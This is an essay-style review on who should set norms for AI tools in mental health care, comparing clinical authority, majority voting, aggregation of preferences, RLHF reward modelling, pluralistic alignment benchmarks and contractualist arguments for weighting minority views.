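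Clinicians make mistakes, and their judgement can conflict with trial results, so "clinicians and trials" cannot be treated as a single authority. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (2026) cites a structured test in which a language model working from clinical guidelines chose poor treatments for bipolar depression less often than community clinicians did. The same review reports substantial gaps in the safety and consistency of leading models, especially over several turns of conversation. Where trials are missing, clinicians have to rely on judgement. *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, proposes that AI could gather a patient's history while a therapist judges when the account is unreliable. The paper presents this division as something to test and bases it partly on clinical reasoning. A norm based on such reasoning deserves respect, but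 less than one based on trials.

### Expertise about outcomes, authority over trade-offs

Suppose a clinician tells a patient that a chatbot lowers depression scores by 3.5 points more than a waiting list does. This is a finding, and a patient who disputes it needs evidence. If the clinician adds that the patient should therefore use the chatbot while waiting, the clinician is assuming that 3.5 points matter more than whatever the patient would give up, such as privacy or the chance to tell a painful story for the first time to a human being. Trials cannot settle that comparison. The patient usually knows more about it than the clinician does, and has to live with the result.

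Clinicians have watched many patients make choices and seen some regret them, and they know that depression can make people expect too little from treatment. So their opinion about a trade-off is often worth hearing, but it is still advice.

The medical scientist Isaac Kohane gives an example of how little the facts may decide in Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions — But For Whom?* (2025). A researcher twice gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, the same medical evidence about a short boy with low growth hormone levels. The model recommended treatment when asked to answer as a specialist in children's hormones, but gave scientific grounds for refusing to pay when asked to answer as a health insurer's representative.

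### Where clinicians disagree

If clinicians agreed on trade-offs, a service might reasonably start from their shared view. Chandak and colleagues tested for such agreement by giving 25 physicians 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable recommendations that served different values. In one case, the physician had to decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. Agreement was 0.244, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither recommendation had the support of more than 70% of the physicians.

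The study's cases were designed as dilemmas, so they cannot show how often doctors disagree in ordinary practice. They do show that physicians with the same training can read the same facts and choose differently. The physicians also differed on which values were at stake. When eight of them marked the values each recommendation would promote or violate, pairs agreed only 59% of the time on average.

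The language models in the study were much more consistent. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in about 82% of the cases, and the models were no less consistent on the cases that split the doctors. Most of the models' priorities fell within the range found among the physicians. But a patient who disagrees with one doctor can look for another, whereas a service that uses one model for everybody applies the same priorities to everybody. A developer who is told to follow clinical norms still has to decide which physician's priorities those should be.

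Clinicians also disagreed when OpenAI asked them how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or advising on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed over 1,800 replies found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from its predecessor, GPT-4o. But they agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had picked between two verdicts at random.

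Some of the standards OpenAI used also go beyond medicine. The company trains ChatGPT to encourage real-world relationships. In one sample reply, the model tells a user who prefers AI to people that it is there to add to what people give, not replace it. Many clinicians would approve of this reply, but a housebound person who is content with a chatbot's company might reasonably find it presumptuous.

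Therapists are divided about most uses of automation but largely reject chatbots that work without a clinician. *Clinician Perceptions of AI in Care* (Stephenson, Eadie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 62 US mental health professionals in late 2024. It found that 79% did not consider chatbots promising without a licensed clinician involved, compared with 44% when one was. Just over half (53%) supported AI for billing, and opinion on automated notes split almost evenly, with 38% in favour and 39% against. The survey was small and included no psychiatrists. Three of its four authors belong to OPTT Health, whose mailing lists supplied part of the sample.

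The professionals were most willing to automate paperwork and least willing to automate therapy. Concern for patients would explain this, but so would concern for their own jobs, which 36% said they worried about. Motives are similarly hard to separate in *Psychotherapists' Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy* (Kuang, Pope and Zhang, 2026), which reports interviews with 18 US therapists. The therapists trusted AI as long as they controlled it, and distrusted it when companies or insurers might be setting the terms of its use. Keeping control can let therapists protect patients from a bad tool, but it also protects their own standing.

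Other parties have interests that favor automation. Kohane points out that hospitals on thin margins may be drawn to automation that improves billing. Therabot's developers ran the Therabot trial, and the company behind Kai collaborated on the Kai study. Clinicians' views on automation therefore still deserve attention, though their own interests are a reason not to let them write the norms alone.

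### The case for clinical authority

A defender of clinical authority can accept all of this and still make a strong case. Some preferences rest on false beliefs. One patient may refuse AI note-taking because he thinks the software can have him detained, while another may welcome a chatbot because she thinks a therapist reads every message. If the service does what each of them asks, neither gets what they want. Popularity doesn't justify harmful care either, a principle that also underlies professional licensing laws. If the chatbot in the invented service gave dangerous replies to suicidal patients, offering it would be unacceptable even though 700 patients favour the tools.

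However, false beliefs are a reason to correct people, and correction does not always change their minds. Many respondents in the 2022 survey, for instance, were uncomfortable with an unexplained diagnosis even from an AI they knew to be nearly always right. Other beliefs are predictions that clinicians can judge no better than patients can. For example, clinical training would not help anyone tell whether a patient is wrong to fear that the service will use the chatbot as an excuse to cut therapists.

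Clinicians and regulators should be able to veto a dangerous tool, whatever the majority thinks. That veto does not oblige patients to accept every tool that clinicians and regulators allow. It also has to apply to care by people. If a service can provide care without AI only by using untrained staff, patients' preference for a human does not make that care safe.

Deciding what is too dangerous still requires a value judgement. Fifteen safety interventions among 106 Therabot users could seem alarming compared with care at a well-staffed clinic, but tolerable compared with a waiting list on which nobody would have noticed that a patient was suicidal. Reasonable people will disagree somewhat about the limit, but nearly all of them should reject a tool that encourages suicide, which is enough agreement for a minimum standard.

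### A floor of safety and honest information

Clinical norms can therefore require, as a minimum, safety and honest information wherever AI is used in care, regardless of whose values it otherwise serves. Safety at present includes having a person ready to step in when a patient is at risk. Honest information means that a service offering a chatbot because of the Therabot trial should tell patients that Therabot did better than a waiting list, that staff were watching during the trial, and that nobody has yet shown it to be as good as a therapist. Staff who dislike AI have the same duty to be honest, and should not tell patients that chatbots don't work.

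Several choices remain once this minimum is met. Suppose clinicians establish that all three tools in the hypothetical service are safe, and that the chatbot helps the average willing patient. The service still has to decide what happens to patients who express no choice, and whether to spend 200 clinician hours a year on human-only care for the 100 patients who reject automation. Clinicians can estimate how much treatment those hours would otherwise provide, but their training gives them no special authority to decide whether it is fair for the other 900 patients to give up that treatment.

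## Counting preferences and building AI for many value systems

If clinical training cannot settle what is fair to the other patients, the patients could decide for themselves. In the invented service, 700 patients would vote for adoption and 100 against, with 200 indifferent.

### The case for following the majority

Voting treats patients as equals. Nobody has to prove that their reasons are good or that they are well enough to hold an opinion, which matters to people whose psychiatrists have overruled them. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, simple majority voting is the only method that always gives a result (even if it is a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one more vote break a tie. If the service required 90% support before adopting a tool, for instance, it would not be treating both options alike, because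 the rule favours the way things are now.

A vote can also make a decision legitimate, since the losers had as much say as the winners and may win next time. That argument is weaker when the same people lose every time. If the 100 refusers lose the votes on notes, then triage, then the chatbot, and the service lets therapists go after each one, a later majority may struggle to bring back human-only care.

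The simplest argument for majority rule is that it gives the most people what they want, but how many people that is depends on the options offered. If the service promised human-only care to anyone who asked for it, the 60 patients who refuse the tools only for themselves might stop opposing them, leaving 40 against. A vote also records people's current opinions, which deliberation might change.

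### Adding up gains and losses

Majority rule ignores how much people care. A patient who thinks automatic notes would be mildly convenient has the same vote as one who would leave treatment rather than let software record her. To account for this difference, utilitarians recommend adding up how much everyone gains or loses and choosing the option with the highest total.

Suppose adopting the tools would benefit each supporter by 1 unit, harm each refuser by 8 and not affect anyone else. The total is negative, so the service should not adopt them. Now suppose that 50 of the supporters would gain 10 units each, because the hours saved would let therapists see them before a crisis, while the other 650 would still gain 1 each. The total is now positive, so the service should adopt the tools.

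| Assumption | Supporters gain | Refusers lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every supporter gains 1 | 700 | 800 | −100 |
| 50 supporters gain 10, the other 650 gain 1 | 1,150 | 800 | +350 |

The vote would be 700 to 100 under either assumption. Adoption fails under the first if refusers lose more than 7 units each on average, and under the second if they lose more than 11.5.

The total also depends on which losses count. Forty of the refusers object to the tools in anyone's care, so part of their combined loss of 320 units comes from what happens to other patients. Some people would exclude feelings about someone else's treatment from the sum. Excluding just over 100 of those units would make adoption win under the first assumption too.

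These numbers are invented, and a real service would struggle to find true ones. It could learn how strongly each patient feels about one thing compared with another. Suppose a refuser would wait up to eight months to avoid the chatbot, while a supporter would wait up to one month to get it. The refuser's preference is eight times as strong only if a month of waiting is equally bad for both of them. A month may be a nuisance to someone with mild anxiety and terrifying to someone who is suicidal. Watching more of their choices would not help, because a patient would make exactly the same choices if all her gains and losses were ten times as large.

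*Gender differences in preferences for mental health apps in the general population* (Jagemann, Stegemann and colleagues, 2024) comes as close as any study to measuring these trade-offs. In 2023, 2,108 adults in Germany saw 20 sets of three imaginary treatments and could pick one treatment from each set or none. The treatments differed in provider (a psychotherapist or an AI), cost, content and speed of feedback. Cost accounted for 55% of what drove respondents' choices, provider for 31%, content for 10% and speed for 4%. About 8% preferred AI. On average, having a psychotherapist instead of an AI mattered about as much to respondents as paying €35 a month instead of €120.

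The low figure for waiting time is misleading, because participants chose between feedback within an hour and feedback within three days. In Germany, patients wait about 142 days on average between a first consultation and the start of therapy, so the study doesn't show how many people would wait that long to see a person.

It also doesn't solve the problem of comparing people. The four percentages add up to 100 for every respondent, so someone who cares desperately about both provider and price looks the same as someone who cares mildly about both. Money is no better as a common unit, because €85 a month means more to a poor patient than to a rich one. Once a service announces that it will count strength of feeling, everyone also has a reason to exaggerate.

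Still, people compare strength of need all the time, and health care depends on it. A nurse can put chest pain ahead of a sprained ankle without a common unit for both. In the same way, staff could reasonably judge that a patient who dreads being monitored after years of forced treatment has more at stake than one who finds online booking handy. Such judgements are too rough to tell a loss of 6 units from a loss of 8, which is the difference that decides the first version of the case. They are more useful for helping a service decide what to find out, which here is above all whether those 50 patients exist. The service could investigate that by looking at who reached a crisis while waiting. Some philosophers would compare the largest complaint that any one person has on each side, instead of adding complaints together.

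### How training pools people's ratings

Developers also have to combine people's preferences when they train an AI. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People say which of two replies they prefer, and the developer pools these judgements to fit a "reward model", a program that gives each reply a single score. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its replies score highly.

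The single score is where the trouble starts. As Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put it, the reward model describes a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's choices at once. They assume that each real person values every reply somewhere between 0 and 1, and chooses reply *x* over reply *y* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

where *u* is the value that person puts on a reply and β measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. When two replies are equally good to someone, the formula gives 50%. When one is much better, it gives nearly 100%.

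Suppose the 1,000 invented patients each compare two replies to a person in distress, one that starts a breathing exercise and one that offers a call with a therapist. The 700 supporters prefer the exercise by 0.125, the 100 refusers prefer the call by 1, and the other 200 are indifferent. If β is 5, about 65% of the supporters choose the exercise, along with half of the indifferent patients and fewer than 1% of the refusers. That makes about 557 choices out of 1,000, so the exercise gets the higher score. But the call has the higher total value across all patients, because the supporters gain 87.5 in total from the exercise and the refusers lose 100.

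The strong feelings are lost because a strong preference can at most make a choice certain. Someone who cares eight times as much still makes only one choice. After training, the model will tend to offer everyone the exercise, including the 100 people who badly wanted the call.

When there are more than two replies to choose from, training favours those that most people find reasonably good. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the standard method ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting score based on how often each reply beats the alternatives. A cautious reply that few people mind can therefore outscore one that some love and others hate. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that developers treat disagreement as noise, and that the resulting harm adds up for users with several unusual preferences.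 A patient who wants blunt replies, religious language and no encouragement to keep chatting may find the model wrong for her in all three ways.

Better mathematics would help only up to a point. Gölz and Yang's team measured how far the average value users get can fall below the best possible average. They proved that when each person makes just one comparison, every method has a worst case in which, with β at 5, the best possible average is about 2.5 times what the method achieves. A rival method, which looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons, has a stronger guarantee than RLHF. But the calculation assumes that one person's 0.5 is worth the same as another's.

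*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports that a model's behaviour changed with who the raters were, which rating scale they used and how the developers combined conflicting ratings. Averaging the ratings is harmless where nearly everyone agrees, for example that a chatbot must not encourage suicide. It does more damage on questions such as when a chatbot should offer to connect someone with a human, where the average may suit hardly any of the people who have strong views.

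### What OpenAI asked the public

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a set of rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared those rules with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible replies to each. A separate AI then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec. On average, the participants agreed with this AI about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

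The 80% agreement is encouraging, but it is an average, so some people may have agreed almost always and others much less. OpenAI had also trained the ranking AI on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect that training instead of the rules. Everyone in the study could read English, and OpenAI chose the requests.

The company focused on the preferences that participants shared and used them to propose changes to the rules. It adopted some of these changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It also acknowledged that some disagreements reveal cultural divides where "no single default will satisfy everyone", and suggested that it might one day offer several defaults, each for a different set of values.

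A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), looked at the reasons behind the rankings. Participants had rated statements about what a good reply should do on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own. The ratings record strength of feeling, but only up to the limits of the scale. The researchers gave more weight to statements that more people had rated, but less than in proportion. A statement rated by 16 people counted twice as much as one with the same average rated by a single person. The full collection has about 15,000 statements, some of which contradict each other. For a question about polygyny in Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary and another wanted the Islamic context.

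The team also made a shorter version, with up to four compatible statements for each request, which they say often reflects the participants' dominant views. When they used the statements to score new replies, the scores ordered pairs of replies the same way as the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. As one would expect from an average, the scores were worse at predicting an individual's choice, getting it right only a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would get 50%.

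Participants in the original study could choose only among a chatbot's replies. They could say a reply was too cold or too preachy, but anyone who thought no chatbot should answer the question could not rank that option first.

### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means designing an AI to reflect several value systems instead of one average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) sets out three forms. To compare them, suppose a woman asks whether to talk to a chatbot or a person about her father's death.

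An "Overton" model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable at a given time. The model's answer to a question about grief might be that many bereaved people want someone who can share their sadness, that others find it easier to write to a chatbot at night, that some turn to family or a religious leader, and that some think grief needs time rather than treatment. Deciding what counts as reasonable is difficult. A developer could treat "nobody should take their grief to a machine" as an ordinary moral view or as a fringe opinion, and users would never see the decision.

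A "steerable" model adapts its answer to a view that somebody chooses. If the woman says her faith is central to her life, it answers from within that faith. If she says she wants no automation in her care, it tells her how to reach a bereavement counsellor and leaves out the breathing exercise. This form comes closest to treating her as an individual, but she has to know what she wants and say so, which may be hard for someone in distress. A service could also steer the model for her, for instance towards the cheapest option.

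A "distributional" model gives different answers in the same proportions as a particular population would. *Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice?* reports what 82 Australian adults said they would ideally use for future mental health support. Forty-three chose both AI and professionals, 22 professionals only, 16 AI only and one neither. If 82 people put the woman's question to a model that matched this group, about 43 would be told to use both and about 22 to see a professional. Matching these proportions is sensible for predicting a survey, but it would be an odd way to advise a patient because her answer would depend on chance rather than on anything about her.

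Chandak and colleagues looked for these forms of pluralism in 12 language models, which they tested on 50 medical dilemmas. The models did fairly well at describing both sides. For example, a balanced reply about whether to hold a psychiatric patient against his will would mention both his safety and his freedom. On average across all the cases, with both sides weighted equally, the models' explanations mentioned 86% of the values at stake. But their recommendations hardly varied, so a reply can mention a range of values without the decision reflecting that range.

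The researchers also used the recommendations to estimate how much weight each model gave to each value. Autonomy had 44% of the total weight in the combined choices of the 25 physicians, but between 6% and 13% in four of the models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The estimates changed when other physicians relabelled the cases, although the models furthest from the doctors stayed largely the same. If the figures are roughly right, a patient who refuses a treatment for personal reasons would get less support from these models than from a typical doctor in the study. It is still unclear whether developers can steer a model towards different medical values, and Chandak's team cites evidence that current methods have limited success.

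### Tests on health questions

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for pluralistic alignment in health. It contains 13,601 short situation descriptions and 5,245 multiple-choice questions, drawn from existing surveys, polls and collections of moral dilemmas. The item "abstain from vaccination", for example, lists health, autonomy and the duty to protect others as values that a full reply should cover. To test the Overton form, software measures the percentage of the listed values that appear in the model's reply.

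The team tried several methods on eight models. The simplest added an instruction to the prompt asking for diverse views. The most elaborate was Modular Pluralism, in which the main model summarises the output of several smaller models, each trained on writing from a different community. In the models' ordinary, aligned versions, the simple instruction beat Modular Pluralism on all eight and scored highest of any method on seven. The eighth, Qwen2.5-14B, did better with no special method. Its best score was 40.6%, so the replies still missed more than half of the listed values. A model specialised in mental health did only slightly better than its general counterpart with most methods, and worse with Modular Pluralism.

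Later in 2025, *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues) introduced EthosAgents. For each situation, one AI invents six characters, giving each a core value, an ethical outlook, a right or duty, an emotion and a role. One might be a public health official who favours the greatest overall benefit. Another AI writes a comment from each character's point of view, and the main model combines the comments into a reply. In January 2026, a successor, *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues), replaced the characters with a list of 31 values, including honour, karma and fairness. It picks the six most relevant values and makes small changes to a model's internal calculations so that the model writes a comment reflecting each one.

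The table shows the percentage of values that replies covered with each method. The figures for the simple instruction are from VITAL because the later studies left that method out of their comparisons.

| Main model | No special method | Simple instruction | Modular Pluralism | EthosAgents | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
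| LLaMA3-8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 42.7 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 34.9 |

EthosAgents has the highest score in the table, but on Gemma-7B and ChatGPT it did worse than using no special method. The simple instruction beat it on four of the seven models. VISPA is more consistent. It beat the simple instruction on all seven models, though often by only two or three points, and beat EthosAgents on all but the two Qwen models. None of these methods covered half of the values.

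These models are all old now, so the scores are better for comparing methods than for judging what current AI can do. The scoring also tends to favor longer replies, because the software checks each sentence separately and every extra one is another chance to match a value. When people checked a tenth of the VITAL items, they judged only 80% of that sample to be about health, and one of the doubtful items was about spanking children.

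EthosAgents covered 38.0% of the values with one invented character, 43.7% with three and 44.3% with six, so the last three added little. Language models generate all of these characters, and Zheng's team warns that this approach may underrepresent less common views. An AI playing a former psychiatric patient who distrusts hospitals can repeat what such people have written, but it cannot report what the patients of a particular service think or whether the service has answered their complaints.

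*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a country's population into groups by age, gender and, where relevant, education, religion or ethnicity. A language model then generates several points of view within each group and predicts how people would answer a survey question. On VITAL and a larger collection of opinion surveys, the predictions were 8% to 26% closer to people's real answers than those of Modular Pluralism.

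The predictions were slightly better when every group counted equally than when bigger groups counted for more, partly because the model made larger errors about the bigger groups. The result is therefore not an argument for giving small groups extra weight in health care. Demographic groups may also be the wrong groups to use for this subject, since Békés and Aafjes-van Doorn found that general attitudes to AI were a better guide than whether someone was a patient or a clinician.

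### Letting the patient set the values

In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued for what she called value-flexible AI. Her example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments for cancer patients. Any such ranking needs a goal, and ranking treatments by how long they extend life gives longer life priority over, say, less suffering or fewer days in hospital. A doctor who passes on the ranking may never notice this choice. McDougall feared that software with fixed and hidden values would bring back medical paternalism. She wanted systems that make their values explicit and respond to each patient's own goals, so that patient and doctor can discuss them.

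This resembles steering, but it affects which options the patient is offered as well as how the reply sounds. In the invented service, staff could ask new patients what matters most to them. The software might then suggest the chatbot to someone who wants help tonight, handwritten notes to someone who worries about recordings, and a place on a therapist's list to someone who wants a person to listen. It could also show how much longer the last option would take. People who welcome automation would benefit too, because a clinician's doubts about chatbots would no longer prevent them from being offered one.

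Value-flexible design depends on what care is available. If no therapist has an opening, the software can record that a patient wants a therapist but can suggest only the chatbot. Someone also has to ask patients what they want. If the software asks, a patient who rejects automation has to tell it about her history and fears before she can avoid automated care.

### When the objection is to the machine itself

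Every method described here for building many values into an AI changes what the AI says or recommends, but a person who rejects automation objects to the AI being used at all. An Overton reply could include her objection as one view among several, and a steerable chatbot could put her case better than she can, but she would still be reading it from a chatbot. If a chatbot instead matched the spread of views among the service's 1,000 patients, and a tenth of them rejected automation, it would advise about 100 patients not to use it. It would choose those patients at random, so about 90 of the 100 who reject automation would get some other answer, and about 90 who had no objection would be told to stop using it.

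LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that an AI can work almost perfectly, and its users can see exactly how it works, but it can still be misaligned because it serves one group's goals at the expense of another's. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a problem of governance as well as engineering, and that affected communities need ways to contest how a system is used. Someone who refuses automation objects to the service's decision to give her a chatbot, and training the chatbot differently does not change that decision. The chatbot could pass her to a therapist, but only if the service had kept one available.

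## When a minority's view should count for more than its numbers

If the invented service put its three tools to a vote, the 100 patients who reject automation would lose every time. There may be good reasons to give their view extra weight, which could take several forms. A veto would let them stop the service from using a tool on anyone. A stronger voice would give them, say, seats on the deciding committee or a right to a reasoned answer, but leave the decision with the whole body. An exemption would let the service use a tool on everyone else. An argument that supports one of these may not support the others.

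### A larger stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), argue that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. A stake is the difference the options make to how well a person's life goes, so strong feeling alone doesn't create one. Equal votes are fair in a general election because everybody's stake is roughly the same, but when stakes differ, they let people with little to lose outvote people with a lot to lose.

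Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, give the example of three people voting on three proposals. Each person has a great deal at stake in a different proposal, which they support, and a little at stake in the other two, which they oppose. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. If votes are weighted by stakes, all three pass, and each person gets what matters most to them.

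Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove a theorem about weighted voting. Let I(x) stand for how well option x serves a person's interests. In a choice between x and y, that person's vote has the weight

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

where f is a function that can make a gain count for more the worse off a person is. If everyone votes for what serves their own interests, the winner is the option with the higher total of f(I).

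If f gives no priority to the worse off, the weights in the invented case add up to the same totals as the gains and losses, so weighted voting needs the same measurements. If f does give them priority, for example by being the square root, the weights change. A refuser who falls from 9 to 1 then has a weight of 2, and a supporter who rises from 24 to 25 has a weight of about 0.1, so the refuser's vote counts about 20 times as much as the supporter's instead of 8 times. But the same priority would also help a suicidal patient on a waiting list, who is badly off too.

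One objection to weighting votes by stakes is that whoever sets the weights can decide the vote. A health service that wanted the chatbot could find that the people refusing it have little at stake. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* considers another worry, that a person whose vote counts twice seems to have power over someone whose vote counts once, but concludes that unequal weights are sometimes more just. Weighting by stakes might also seem to favor the developer, who may have millions at stake in the contract. Angell and Huseby answer a similar worry about rich voters by arguing that the amount of money at stake does not determine how strong a person's interest is, and that control over one's life matters more to people who have little of it.

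A service can avoid much of the measurement problem by weighting groups rather than individuals. People in treatment have more at stake in an AI therapist than the taxpayers who fund it, and patients on a locked ward have more at stake in camera monitoring than outpatients do. These differences are clear without knowing how the patients would vote, so the extra weight goes to patients who want the tools as well as to those who don't.

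### The strongest single complaint

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. To test a principle, he compares one person's complaint against it with the complaints other individuals would have against the alternatives, one at a time. A reasonable person drops an objection on seeing that every alternative would burden someone else more. Because complaints are compared individually, many small ones cannot combine to outweigh a large one.

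In the first version of the invented case, a refuser loses 8 if the service adopts the tools, and no supporter loses more than 1 if it doesn't. The refuser has the stronger complaint, and would even if there were seven million supporters. In the second version, a patient left waiting in crisis loses 10 without the tools, so her complaint is stronger than the refuser's, even if she is the only such patient.

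People can complain only on their own behalf. The 40 patients who object to anyone using the tools may complain about their own sessions, or about losing the therapists they rely on, but not about a stranger's use of a chatbot. Their complaints do not have to be about well-being, though. A person can reject a rule that assigns burdens by race because it treats her with disrespect, even if a random rule would have given her the same burden. Likewise, a patient who refuses the tools might say that passing her disclosures to software without asking shows her too little respect, however well the software works.

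Critics reply that numbers must matter somewhere. In an example from the philosopher John Taurek, the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and one on another, and the lifeguard can reach only one rock. Each of the six would die without rescue, so nobody's complaint is the strongest, and the lifeguard seems to have no reason to save the five rather than the one. Some of Scanlon's defenders accept this and would toss a coin, which gives everyone an even chance. Others say the lone swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, and that tossing a coin would treat the other four as if they were not there.

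That reply works only when complaints are equal in size, and in some of Derek Parfit's cases they are not. In one, a woman called Blue and a million other people will all die at 30 unless they are helped. We can give Blue 40 more years, or give everyone, including Blue, five more. Blue has the largest complaint, so under Scanlon's test she should get the 40 years. Parfit thought this was clearly wrong.

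Some philosophers therefore add complaints together but leave out any that are trivial beside the strongest complaint on the other side. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, argues that even a theory based on individual complaints can support this compromise. In the invented case, a gain of 1 is presumably too small to set against a loss of 8, so the compromise leaves out the 650 supporters who would gain only that much. The remaining supporters, the 50 patients in crisis, have 500 units at stake and the refusers have 800, so, surprisingly, the service should not adopt the tools.

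| Method | Every supporter gains 1 | 50 supporters gain 10, the rest gain 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Adopt (700 to 100) | Adopt (700 to 100) |
| Adding all gains and losses | Don't adopt (700 to 800) | Adopt (1,150 to 800) |
| Comparing the strongest complaints | Don't adopt (1 to 8) | Adopt (10 to 8) |
| Adding only comparable complaints | Don't adopt (0 to 800) | Don't adopt (500 to 800) |

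All of these methods give a worse answer than they need to because they consider only adopting the tools for everyone or for no one. The service could instead adopt them and exempt the refusers, which would take 200 clinician hours. If the other 1,800 hours are enough for the patients in crisis, the service can take the 200 from the supporters who have least to gain. No supporter then has a complaint larger than 1, and the refusers have none about automation in their own care. By Scanlon's test, this is the best of the three options.

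### A history of coercion or neglect

*Persons or Data Points?* (Skorburg, O'Doherty and Friesen, 2024) gives two arguments for sharing power with people whom psychiatry has harmed. The first is that the people most likely to suffer from a decision should take part in making it, so that the harm doesn't happen again. The second is that moving power to people who have been wronged helps to put the wrong right. The paper is about research, but both arguments also apply to care. Its examples include diagnoses that served to control people, such as drapetomania, a diagnosis for enslaved people who ran away, and homosexuality, which the main American manual of mental disorders listed until 1973.

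One objection is that a past wrong does not show that a present tool is harmful. A chatbot that suggests breathing exercises, for example, is very different from a lobotomy. Many people who refuse automation have never experienced coercion, and a service could make amends in other ways to those who have, such as by paying compensation or setting stricter limits on detention.

The reparative argument does not fully resolve this, but the protective one does, because it depends on current risks. Those risks are greatest where software's output could lead staff to override a patient's wishes, as with risk scores, ward cameras and session notes that a court might obtain, and they are slight for booking software. A history of coercion therefore gives patients a strong claim to influence the riskier tools but hardly any claim over booking.

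Neglect is also a form of mistreatment, and it often leads people to want automation. Someone who has spent a year on a waiting list, or whose community the health service never reached, may want a chatbot for that reason. It would be unfair to count past mistreatment only when it leads people to refuse automation.

### Knowledge from living with a condition

Patients also know things about psychiatric care that staff don't, and staff may fail to believe them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker called such failures epistemic injustice, which means wronging someone as a knower. Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025) describe her two types in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*. In testimonial injustice, a listener believes a speaker too little because of prejudice about the speaker's identity. In hermeneutical injustice, prejudice leaves a society without the concepts it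 needs to understand an experience. Fricker's example was sexual harassment, which women found hard to explain before the term existed.

Both could affect decisions about automation. A manager might discount a former inpatient's warning about ward cameras because of the person's diagnosis. People may also not yet have a good word for what it is like to learn that a trusted confidant was software.

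Crichton, Carel and Kidd argue in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (2017) that psychiatric patients are even more exposed to such injustice than people with physical illnesses, because the stereotypes about them are so powerful. In one of their cases, a man with psychosis truthfully told clinicians that he was the son of a famous Soviet leader, which sounded like a delusion.

Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023), in *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist*, object that a psychiatric diagnosis, unlike race or gender, is often relevant to how reliable a person's account is. They imagine a depressed patient who denies a recent suicide attempt but has abrasions around his neck and a nearly toxic level of a painkiller in his blood. A psychiatrist who simply believed him would fail him. They add that psychiatrists constantly rely on patients' testimony, and that normal good practice, such as checking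 records and calling relatives, already deals with the mistakes in the critics' cases.

No one knows how often these injustices happen. Nielsen and colleagues found no study that had measured them, and they doubt some of the standard examples. In the case that started the field, a woman having stitches after childbirth said that it really hurt, and the doctor answered that he was nearly finished. The critics thought he was dismissing her pain. But an anaesthetic would have meant at least two more needle pricks, and she may have had only one stitch left. A reply on the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2023) points out that patients still report such injustices despite the profession's standards, and suggests that the standards may be part of the problem. These reports are a good reason to investigate, but they don't show how common the injustices are either.

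The case for listening to patients about policy is stronger than the case for believing every individual report. Kious and colleagues allow that hermeneutical injustice may be a useful idea when patient groups seek a say in policy. Doubting one man's claim about his parentage is no reason to doubt what many patients independently say about being watched. Defenders of standpoint theory go further and hold that marginalised people who have reflected critically on their position can spot assumptions that others miss. Skorburg and colleagues cite a review which found that interviewers who had used services themselves may have drawn out criticism that patients would not otherwise have voiced. Some people keep quiet when they expect not to be believed, which *Understanding epistemic injustice among individuals with psychotic experiences* calls "testimonial smothering". So a service that consults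 patients about a chatbot and receives no complaints can't conclude that nobody objects.

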